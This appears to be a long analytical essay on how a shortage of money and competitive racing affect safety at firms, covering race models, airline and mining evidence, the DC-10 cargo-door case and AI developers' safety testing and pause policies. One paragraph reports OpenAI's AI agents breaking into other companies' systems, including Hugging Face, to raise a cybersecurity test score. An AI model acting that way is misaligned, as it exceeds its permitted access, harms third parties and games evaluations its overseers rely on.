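A firm that is losing a race may prefer a risky plan to a safe one with the same average result. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two players who can choose how variable their progress is but not its average speed. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

A laggard may even accept a worse average outcome for a chance to catch up. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, considers two firms with fixed budgets that choose between research paths. If both take the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them never changes. Suppose the leader takes a path with a 50% chance of success and the laggard takes a different one with a 45% chance. The laggard then has a 22.5% chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 27.5% chance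 of falling another step behind. It loses ground on average, but it has more to gain from catching up than to lose from falling further behind, while the leader has more to lose from being caught than to gain from a longer lead. The result requires the two paths to be almost equally good. If one is much better, both firms take it.

In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) finds a stronger result when a firm can also leave the race. The follower gambles, however poor the odds, while it is close enough to the leader, and quits once it falls too far behind. Without the option to gamble, the follower would quit as soon as the leader had even a slight lead.

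In these models, the gambles cannot hurt anyone outside the race. An unusual research method, for example, can be unlikely to succeed but perfectly safe. The models are relevant to safety only if the gambles open to a laggard are also dangerous, as when the quickest way to catch up is to skip tests.

The firms furthest behind may not take the most risk. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero studied professional weightlifters, who have to announce the weight they will attempt. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further back took less. This partly agrees with Liu's model, in which a follower gambles only while it can still catch up.

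### How a shortage of money can make a race safer

A firm short of money also spends less on speed, so it trains fewer or smaller models, which may be less dangerous. If it halves the number of risky projects but the risk from each one rises by 50%, its total risk falls by a quarter. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* reports a similar pattern in the oil and gas industry, where firms in financial distress pollute more per unit produced but may also shrink.

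An accident can also end a firm's funding. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout describes it, a firm takes more care if accidents are the main threat to its survival and less care if poor profits are. Suppose $1 billion of testing would cut a start-up's chance of a ruinous accident from 6% to 1%, but would raise its chance of running out of money from 20% to 30%. Its chance of surviving is 75% without the tests and 69% with them, so it skips them. Now suppose investors are wary of untested systems, which raises the start-up's chance of running out of money without the tests to 40%. Its chance of surviving without them falls to 56%, below the 69% with them, so it does the tests.

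A start-up's caution may depend on what its investors ask for. Trout suspects that falling behind is the greatest threat to many AI start-ups, since they spend money quickly and investors may leave if growth stalls. A serious accident somewhere in the industry might change that. Bankruptcy can also change a firm's incentives. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, found that American firms broke their water pollution limits 50% more often as they approached bankruptcy, but that the rate fell back to its earlier level once they had filed.

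Some firms will quit before the risk of running out affects their safety decisions. In a war of attrition, a firm that can see its rival will outlast it should leave at the start with its cash unspent, and once it has left, it cannot cause an accident in the race. In Liu's model, by contrast, the follower gambles first and leaves later. A firm is more likely to leave without gambling if it has something else to sell, as several AI start-ups did in 2024.

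The richer firm can pause with little added risk of losing when its rival is close to running out of money. Suppose the richer firm has enough money to continue indefinitely, and both firms again have a discovery rate of 0.15. Stopping for half a year of testing lowers its chance of winning by 3.6 percentage points if its rival will never run out of money, by 2.4 points if the rival has four years left, and by only 0.7 points if the rival has one year left. Even stopping for the whole of the rival's last year would lower it by only about one point. The richer firm would still receive the prize later and have to pay its staff in the meantime.

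In one case in Liu's model, the leader does the reverse and gambles when the follower is about to drop out, hoping to push it out. The gamble has better average returns than steady work, but not by enough for the leader to take it in ordinary circumstances. The two results differ because the rival leaves for different reasons. If the rival will run out of cash on a known date whatever the leader does, the leader can wait, but it can hasten the exit of a rival that leaves when it falls too far behind. AI start-ups are probably somewhere in between, since investors decide how much money to give them partly based on how far behind they are.

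### When the owners would die too

Limited liability protects owners' money, but it wouldn't save their lives in a catastrophe, and some leaders of AI companies believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Trout cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%.

In the earlier example, one firm had $100 billion to lose and the other had $10 billion. If the accident would also kill the owners, and they care about this as much as they would about losing another $100 billion, the richer firm spends $3.7 billion on safety instead of $3.0 billion, and the poorer one spends $3.1 billion instead of $0.7 billion. The chance of an accident is then about 0.5% at the richer firm and 0.9% at the poorer one, so the difference in wealth hardly matters.

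The owners still don't count the deaths of everyone else. At $10 million a life, an accident that killed eight billion people would do $80,000 trillion of harm. If the same formula held, it would be worth spending almost $17 billion to reduce the chance of such an accident to one in 80 million. The owners would spend only $3 billion or $4 billion, even if they had plenty of money.

Fear of death also makes owners careful only if they believe in the danger. Suppose the poorer firm's owners think that the chance of an accident without safety spending is 2%, when it is really 20%. They then spend $0.8 billion on safety, which leaves the true chance at 9%, almost as high as when they had only money to lose. Owners also spend less if they think a rival has an even chance of killing them anyway. Their own caution would then protect them only half the time, so their spending falls from $3.1 billion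 to $2.4 billion.

The people who most fear the technology may also be the most determined to win the race. Trout doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to pay for an accident, and argues that the industry's leaders believe the race could decide humanity's fate. A leader who believes that, and trusts a rival less than themselves, may cut corners on safety however much money the company has.

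### What decides the direction

Most of these forces fit into one condition. Let W be what a firm's place in the race is worth if it skips the tests and has no accident, and W′ what it is worth after the delay. Let q be the chance that skipping them causes an accident that ends the firm's race, and D whatever else the people in charge would lose in that accident, such as their other businesses or their lives. They will do the tests if

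q(W + D) > W − W′.

For a $20 billion prize, and a rival that keeps working, the tests are worth half a year's delay if q is above these values:

| Other losses, D | Firm with four years of money | Firm with one year of money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 50% |
| $10 billion | 6% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 0.9% | 1.3% |

A short runway therefore weakens safety most when the people in charge have little to lose besides the race, when testing uses up cash that nobody will replace, and when investors reward speed. If D is large, the length of the runway makes little difference to safety.

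A firm with less money would be the more careful one only if the two firms also differed in some other way. The most plausible difference is that a rich firm can survive an accident that would put a poor one out of business. Suppose the four-year firm would survive nine accidents in ten and has nothing else to lose. No risk of an accident would then be high enough to make it accept the delay, whereas the one-year firm would accept it if the risk were above 50%. A start-up that needs new investors every year may resemble the poor firm, and a laboratory inside a profitable company may resemble the rich one.

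In a race between a firm with one year of money and one that can continue indefinitely, the poorer firm, with nothing else to lose, will skip safety tests even if doing so has a 49% chance of ending its race. The richer firm will run the tests if skipping them has more than a 0.8% chance of ending its own race, as long as it cannot drive its rival out sooner by hurrying.

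## Evidence on money trouble and safety, from airlines to AI developers

The theory implies that a firm short of money will often take less care. Nobody has measured this in a race to develop advanced AI, but economists have measured it in older industries. They have studied airlines most closely, because governments record accidents and American airlines have long had to report their finances in detail.

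### Airlines

An early study, Golbe (1986), found no link between profitability and accidents at 11 of the trunks, the large, established American airlines, in 1963–66 and 1967–70. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of research on airline safety, reports that the more profitable airlines in the study had slightly more accidents, but that the difference could easily have been chance.

Golbe's sample was probably too small to detect an effect of plausible size. It covered eleven airlines over eight years, or 88 airline-years. At 1.35 accidents per airline per year, the average in a later and larger sample, those airlines would have had about 120 accidents. If the more profitable half truly had 12% fewer accidents, chance would still typically shift the measured difference by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

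*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) uses a larger sample of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compares each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales). A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

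This estimate is borderline, at 1.8 times its standard error, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. Lasting differences in management, which might make some airlines both more profitable and safer, can't explain why the same airline has more accidents after a year of low profits. Rose used the previous year's profits, so the cost of the accidents can't explain the low profits either.

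The link was clearest for smaller airlines. Rose's estimates, comparing each airline with itself, imply these changes when the margin is five points higher:

| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Medium | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Large | 3% fewer, not clearly different from zero | 4% more |

Incidents are hazardous events that do not result in an accident, and the incident figures cover only 1981 to 1986. Airlines can fail to report incidents, so the rise among the largest airlines may mean only that profitable ones reported more. Reporting was patchy, since airlines reported almost no incidents on international flights. The accident figures are more trustworthy but less precise, and Rose could not rule out that airlines of all sizes responded equally.

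A low profit margin also doesn't necessarily mean that a firm will soon run out of money. Rose tested working capital too, which is a firm's cash and other short-term assets minus the bills it must soon pay. This is closer to a measure of how long the money will last. Medium-sized airlines with more working capital reported fewer incidents, but the opposite was true of small and large airlines. The evidence on working capital is therefore mixed, unlike the fairly solid result for profits.

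*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) also found fewer serious accidents at Canadian airlines with higher margins, according to the summary in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016). The Canadian study found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines with negative equity, which owed more than their assets were worth. Limited liability should matter most at these airlines, because their owners have little left to lose.

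A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, instead found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Perhaps managers cut back on safety when a small saving would let them reach the goal, and stop when the goal is out of reach. If so, an airline slightly short of its goal is a greater safety concern than one close to bankruptcy.

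More competition did not make flying more dangerous overall. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and the accident rate was 54% lower in the next ten years than in the previous ten. But new airlines had a worse record. Rose's review reports that from 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was one in 870,000 flights on 19 new airlines, compared with one in 11.8 million on established ones. Money trouble may have contributed, since most of the new airlines had gone out of business by 1991. However, new airlines also lack experience, and the risk figure for them is based on three fatal accidents.

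### Factories, recalls and mines

Injuries at work are far more common than plane crashes, so researchers can detect smaller effects. Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 for about 25,000 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. For a workplace with the average rate, that is 4.4 injuries a year per hundred employees instead of 4.1. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

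The evidence for cash was again weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They warn that the result for debt is not strong evidence of cause and effect, since a company may borrow because its business is changing in ways that also affect safety.

Three events help test whether cash flow affects injuries, because they gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unconnected with safety. In 2004 the government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In the 2008 financial crisis, companies with a lot of debt falling due struggled to refinance it, as Elpida did in 2012. And when the price of oil rose, oil companies had more money for their other businesses. Together, the three tests suggest that an increase in cash flow of one standard deviation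 reduces injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test has the least data, with only 19 exposed companies, but another cause is unlikely to have produced similar results in all three.

However, Filer and Golbe (2003), whom Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Their sample was small, and a company might cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule.

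Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) used product recalls to study customer safety in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*. Companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls. However, a recall requires the company to admit the fault, so recalls understate the problem if companies in financial trouble are slower to do so.

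Financial pressure can make a company less safe well before it runs out of money. Lenders can intervene when a borrower breaks a condition of its loan, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the cost-cutting they demand makes workplaces more dangerous. Rich companies cut costs too. BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world when its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 people, and American investigators partly blamed cost-cutting.

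None of these studies separates a shortage of money from haste, which matters more in a race. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates them using three decades of data on American metal mines. When the world price of a mine's metal rises, the mine has more money for safety, but each hour it spends on training or repairs costs it more in lost sales. On balance, a 10% rise in price led to about 1.5% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter, and about 1.3% more violations of safety rules.

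Charles and colleagues then looked for mines that received extra cash without this reason to hurry. Many companies own several mines. If one owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more cash to spend at the gold mine, while an hour of lost gold production costs the same as before. A 10% rise in the prices of the metals from a company's other mines reduced injuries at a mine by about 0.2%. Extra cash made mines safer, but the reason to hurry had the larger effect when the price of a mine's own metal rose. The two figures don't fairly measure which effect is stronger, since only part of the extra cash from the other mines reaches a given mine.

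An AI developer in a booming market is like a mine whose metal has just risen in price. It can afford more testing than before, but each week of testing costs it more in lost sales. If the mining result carries over to AI, developers could become less careful as they become richer.

### The DC-10 and the TriStar

In 1968, the American companies Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas began building very similar aircraft, the L-1011 TriStar and the DC-10. Both were wide-body airliners with three engines, and they competed for the same customers.

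Lockheed had chosen a new British engine, the RB211, which Rolls-Royce had promised at a fixed price. Developing it cost far more than Rolls-Royce had planned. Its carbon-fibre fan blades broke in simulated bird strikes, and the company had to replace them with titanium ones. On 4 February 1971 Rolls-Royce went into receivership. The British government took over its engine business but would finish the RB211 only if the American government backed Lockheed financially, because Lockheed had also lost a lot of money on military contracts.

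In August 1971 Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed. The bill passed the Senate by 49 to 48. Without the guarantee, Lockheed would probably have gone bankrupt. The DC-10 entered service that month, and Lockheed's TriStar followed in April 1972.

The DC-10's rear cargo door had a dangerous fault. Baggage handlers could force its handle shut when the latches had not closed properly, and because the door opened outwards, the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against those latches. If the door came off in flight, air would rush out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin could break the floor between them. The cables that controlled the tail ran through that floor. In a ground test in May 1970, a door blew out and part of the floor collapsed. McDonnell Douglas modified the door, but not enough to solve the problem.

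On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed and damaged the controls, but the pilots landed in Detroit and everyone survived. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have ordered airlines to fix the door. Its head instead accepted an assurance from the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division that the company would handle the fix through service bulletins, which airlines were not legally required to follow.

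Two weeks later Dan Applegate, an engineer at the fuselage subcontractor, Convair, warned in an internal memo that more doors were bound to open over the next 20 years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His superior did not dispute the facts, but pointed out that Convair might have to pay for the changes if it raised the matter. Convair never passed the warning on.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris and crashed in a forest, killing all 346 people on board. McDonnell Douglas's records wrongly showed that the door had received a support plate, one of the 1972 modifications.

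The faulty door was on an aircraft made by McDonnell Douglas, which was profitable throughout, while its rival Lockheed was close to bankruptcy. Running out of money therefore doesn't seem to be why McDonnell Douglas cut corners. Its Douglas division had almost run out of money in 1966, before McDonnell bought it, and some habits from that period may have survived into the design of the DC-10. But that can't explain the decision in 1972, when the company had the money to fix every door.

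The timing suggests that rivalry explains that decision better than money trouble does. Airlines were still choosing between the two aircraft, and a government order would have told them publicly that the DC-10 was unsafe. Convair's silence had more to do with money, but the concern was who would pay for the repair, and its parent company, General Dynamics, was in no danger of closing. The Soviet N1 rocket is a better example of dwindling resources affecting safety, because its builders skipped a ground test when they were short of both money and time, though it has the same difficulty.

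Lockheed's position could have made it more careful for two reasons. The engine's troubles delayed the TriStar, which gave engineers more time, and a second disaster might have ended the company. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much evidence behind it. Lockheed did take desperate risks elsewhere. It spent about $12 million on secret payments in Japan, partly to bribe officials so that an airline would buy TriStars. McDonnell Douglas later pleaded guilty to charges over secret payments to sell DC-10s, so such payments weren't limited to the poorer firm.

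The guarantee kept Lockheed in the race for another ten years. It built 250 TriStars, lost about $2.5 billion on them and announced in 1981 that it would stop building them.

### Less testing as the money grew

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for about six months before releasing it. At the time, OpenAI had almost no revenue and no close rival, and Microsoft had not yet made its $10 billion investment.

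In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, which may also be true.

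Less than two weeks before that report, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round, the largest ever for a private company. The money was not completely secure, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. Even so, OpenAI was much further from running out of money than it had been in 2022. If being close to running out were the main reason for cutting tests, OpenAI should have tested GPT-4 the least.

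In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned and at a time when the company's revenue was more than doubling each year. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

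Google, which is in no danger of running out of money, has also released a model before its safety report was ready. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety information about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental.

Developers' safety policies also take rivals' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since October 2024.

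Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company since 2023 to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026, less than two weeks after raising $30 billion, Anthropic dropped the promise to do this regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

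These decisions are good evidence of pressure from rivals, because the developers gave competition as a reason and had plenty of money when they made the changes. They are weaker evidence that fear of running out played no part. A developer that cut tests to save money would have reason to cite its rivals instead, because admitting the real motive would frighten investors. Falling behind can also make a developer run out of money if its investors abandon it, so a developer with $30 billion in the bank may still hurry because it will need another $30 billion next year.

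Among AI developers, xAI may come closest to showing how running short of money affects safety. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that it was burning about $1 billion a month. In July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its rivals usually published, and it didn't supply one until August. However, xAI had just raised $10 billion. The missing report could also be explained by its rush to catch up as a late entrant, or by its founder Elon Musk's dislike of many of the restrictions that other developers put on their models.

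### Caution when it costs something

AI developers have sometimes accepted delays. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back to do more safety testing and to avoid starting a race. Anthropic was then a small company with no products to sell, so the runway formula would suggest the opposite choice, unless its leaders cared about much more than winning, which they say they did.

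OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. The pause was expensive because OpenAI was expecting to burn $45 billion that year. Evidently, an accident that has already happened can outweigh both kinds of pressure, at least for a while.

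Anthropic was calling for a wider slowdown by then. In June it said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should decide the rules. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies take long enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, arguing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei also wrote that commercial incentives could make the risks worse by encouraging "a race to the bottom".

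In the first of the plan's three steps, which Anthropic committed to on its own, outside evaluators get the kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. Anthropic therefore acted alone on the step that would delay it least, and made the slowdown depend on others. A developer that feared losing its place to rivals would do the same, regardless of how much money it had.

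Critics noticed that the proposal suited Anthropic's finances. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was about to sell shares to the public. A leader gains if everyone slows down and keeps their places. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that a race costing billions might not be the best sales pitch. Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal, and their companies would save money too if everyone trained fewer large models.

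A company can have a commercial motive for supporting a slowdown and still be sincerely concerned about safety. Its support is poor evidence of which pressure it feels, because a joint slowdown relieves both financial pressure and worry about safety.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, the month of Anthropic's share sale. In it, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, for the sake of its mission, and calls the tendency of competition to drive a race to the bottom "very real". The first claim is hard for outsiders to check because they don't know what Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

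Some evidence suggests that safety work grows as developers do. Google DeepMind's main team for the safety of advanced AI grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, according to its members. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI risks. If that fraction has stayed about the same, its safety budget must have grown greatly. But a larger developer also has more models and more users to protect. Safety spending per model or as a share of research would therefore be a better measure, but developers don't regularly publish either figure.

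### How to tell the two pressures apart

The timing of cuts to safety testing should differ depending on whether the cause is pressure from rivals or lack of money. If rivals are the cause, we would expect developers to shorten tests when a competitor is about to release something, however much cash they have, and Google to do so as much as OpenAI. If lack of money is the cause, we would expect tests to get shorter in the months before a funding round closes and longer again once the money arrives, with no such cycle at developers with rich parent companies.

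A researcher would need each test's start and end dates, the number of people and amount of computing power it used, and the developer's cash at the time. Anthropic now has to publish its cash position every quarter. The evaluators it has let in could record the rest, if their agreements allowed them to publish it.

It is hard to find a change in funding that doesn't also affect the race itself. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 would not be a suitable test, because it made money scarcer and also lowered what investors thought the prize was worth, like a fall in the price of a mine's own metal. A closer match to the sister mines would be an investor that gets into financial trouble elsewhere, such as a Gulf state fund after a fall in the price of oil. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 came close. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic and failed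 for reasons unrelated to AI. But Anthropic already had the money, so it lost only a possible source of more funding.

Even good records might not soon show whether money trouble affects how long AI developers test their models. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, giving 60 releases in three years, and half of those come from developers short of money. If testing time varies by about 50% between releases for other reasons, researchers could distinguish a difference between the two groups from chance only if it were more than about 26%. The effects of money in other industries were mostly between 5% and 15%. Detecting a 12% difference would require about 280 releases, which would take 14 years at the same rate.

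## Models of AI races with scarce resources and a risk of disaster

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest developer wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

Three models from 2026 extend this race. In one, the developers have limited resources. In another, they can watch each other and decide when to stop. The third estimates how much competition speeds them up. An accident in these models ends the race for everyone, whereas in the earlier examples about safety tests it ended the race only for the careless firm.

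### A limited budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster the paper calls "doom".

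In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms raises the risk of doom, because a larger share goes to speed. Below a critical number of firms, the firms expect to gain from achieving AGI on average. Above that number, they race even though they expect to lose by it. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more.

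A simplified version, with invented functions, shows where such a cutoff can come from. Suppose N identical firms each put a share σ of their resources into speed, and σ is also the chance that the winner causes doom. A safe winner earns V, and doom costs every firm D. A firm with resources R succeeds at a rate of σR a year, and r is the discount rate. If all the firms choose the same σ, the race is worth

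U = σ[V − (V + ND)σ] / (r/R + Nσ)

to each of them. No firm wants to change its own speed when

V − 2(V + D)σ = U.

The left side is what a little more speed adds to the firm's expected winnings, after allowing for the extra chance of doom. The right side is what the firm gives up by ending the race sooner. The cutoff is where the race is worth nothing. With U at zero, the first formula gives σ = V/(V + ND) and the second gives σ = V/(2V + 2D). Both hold only if

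N = 2 + V/D.

The cutoff is three firms if a firm would lose as much from doom as it would gain from winning, and four if it would lose half as much.

Extra resources bring AGI closer whatever any one firm does, so each firm worries less about when it arrives. Below the cutoff, firms hurry because they want AGI soon. Extra resources make them less impatient, so they can develop it more safely. Above the cutoff, firms would welcome a delay, which gives each of them a reason to go slowly, but extra resources weaken that reason.

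The chance of doom is calculated with V equal to D and a discount rate of 5%. If each firm spent everything on speed, a firm with few resources would need ten years on average to succeed, and a firm with ten times the resources would need one year.

| Number of firms | Few resources | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | 30% | 31% |

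In this version, resources matter a lot to a firm on its own and very little in a crowded race. Different functions would give different percentages and could move the cutoff.

Having more firms raises the risk because each is less likely to win and more likely to suffer from a rival's disaster. This makes staying in the race worth less, so a firm gives up less by rushing to end it. Suppose V and D are both $20 billion and there are five firms with few resources. Each expects to lose $1.9 billion by racing, but $3.8 billion by standing aside while the others carry on. Dziuda explains their result in much the same way in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. She says a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

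### Deciding who stops first

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other over time. Each advances its technology at a steady speed until it decides to stop for good, after which it keeps earning from what it has built. Until both have stopped, they face the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk at any moment depends only on the more advanced technology.

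A firm compares the percentage by which another year's progress would raise its profits with the yearly hazard of losing them. In one of the paper's examples, counting time in years, progress enlarges the market by 30% a year. If the firms are level, a firm that pulls ahead would gain another 50% a year by taking customers from its rival. The hazard starts at 20% a year and passes the firm's total gain of 80% after about 3.5 years.

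A firm that always assumed its rival's technology was frozen at its current level would overestimate the profit from further progress, because the rival is advancing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium neither goes past the point where a firm making that assumption would stop. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will stop as well, because the rival has too little left to gain.

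In the same example, rivalry adds to the danger. A firm whose rival was stuck at the starting point would stop after 1.9 years, because it would already have most of the customers. The chance of a disaster by then is 44%, compared with 78% after 3.5 years.

### When a rival's decision is hard to see

The limit can fail if firms learn of a stop late. In another of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year, and the hazard is 100% a year, so a disaster would come after one year on average. Each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did.

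If both firms stop, each can expect profits worth ten years at the current rate. If both race for ever, each can expect 1.2 years' worth, and a firm that stops while its rival never notices can expect 0.7. Stopping first therefore risks about half a year's profit for a chance at almost ten years' worth. It is worthwhile as long as the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice. If the rival takes longer, racing for ever is an equilibrium, even though it makes disaster certain. When the technology is less dangerous, the rival must notice sooner for stopping first to be worthwhile. With a hazard of 60% a year, the limit is seven years.

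Fast detection leads to a short war of attrition over who stops first, since the firm that stops second gains some ground before it learns that the other has stopped. If detection takes five weeks on average, stopping second is worth roughly 0.75 years of profit, but each year that both continue costs about 7.5 years of profit. Under the basic war of attrition formula, a firm will wait only if its rival is stopping at a rate of about ten a year, so the standoff should last weeks.

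A firm may also suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Suppose the hazard is 100% a year again and detection takes two years on average. If each firm thinks there is less than a 9% chance that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race for ever. Above 17%, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium. If each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms both fail to stop is at most 4%. These thresholds are low because the hazard is high. With a hazard of 60% a year, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm thinks the other is at least 38% likely to be rational.

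Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help two firms that distrust each other. It makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival will follow sooner. But each firm also loses less by continuing until it is sure the other has stopped, and this can cause a plan to stop on the same day to fail.

These results depend on the firms being able to remove the danger by stopping. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect when players deploy. Every player would suffer the same loss, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting.

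In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can also pause and restart. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research. When the hazard of racing is low, firms can't sustain pacing. At intermediate hazards, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high hazards only pacing is.

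In one example from the intermediate range, a firm with a small lead would expect only 1.5% less profit if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, but that is enough to make it race. Both firms can slow down if each expects that the other will start racing as soon as it does. Hidden progress weakens this threat, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The threat also works less well on a firm that is running out of money. A firm with six months of cash has little to lose from a race that would last for years. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience can make pacing harder but never makes it easier, and a firm that doubts it will survive has good reason to be impatient.

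### If the reckless rival runs out of money

Development costs the firms nothing in either of these models, so they can't run out of money and stop only by choice. Adding a limit to the models on how long each firm's money lasts matters most when one firm would never choose to stop.

In the example with a hazard of 100% a year, suppose everyone knows that the reckless rival has money for one more year. The other firm gains nothing by stopping first, since the danger continues as long as the rival does. It should keep going until the rival's money is gone and then stop too. Disaster is no longer certain, but there is still a 63% chance that it happens before the money runs out. The chance is 98% if the money lasts four years and 39% if it lasts six months.

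In the example where both firms stop after 3.5 years, suppose one runs out of money after the first year. What happens next depends on what becomes of its products:

| After one firm runs out of money | When development stops | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Its products disappear | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Its products stay on sale but never improve | 2.3 years | 54% |
| A buyer continues its research | 3.5 years | 78% |

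The survivor stops almost immediately if the other firm's products disappear, because it has no customers left to take. These figures come from applying the paper's formulas to a case that Fudenberg and Koh do not consider, and they hold only if the survivor knows its rival has stopped. That might be easier to know after a bankruptcy, which is public, than after a promise to stop training. It would be harder to know if the company kept selling products under the same name, as several AI start-ups did in 2024.

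### Why three laboratories might take 18 months or 69

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories as they advance from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI more capable. A laboratory that works faster is more likely to win the commercial prize, but it reaches each stage with less safety knowledge. A disaster at any laboratory wipes out what all three have at stake.

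The racing laboratories use 50% of their computing power for this research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of disaster. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would use 0.06%, finish in 69 months and have a 6% chance of disaster. They would take only about four times as long with this much smaller share because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so research still speeds up over time.

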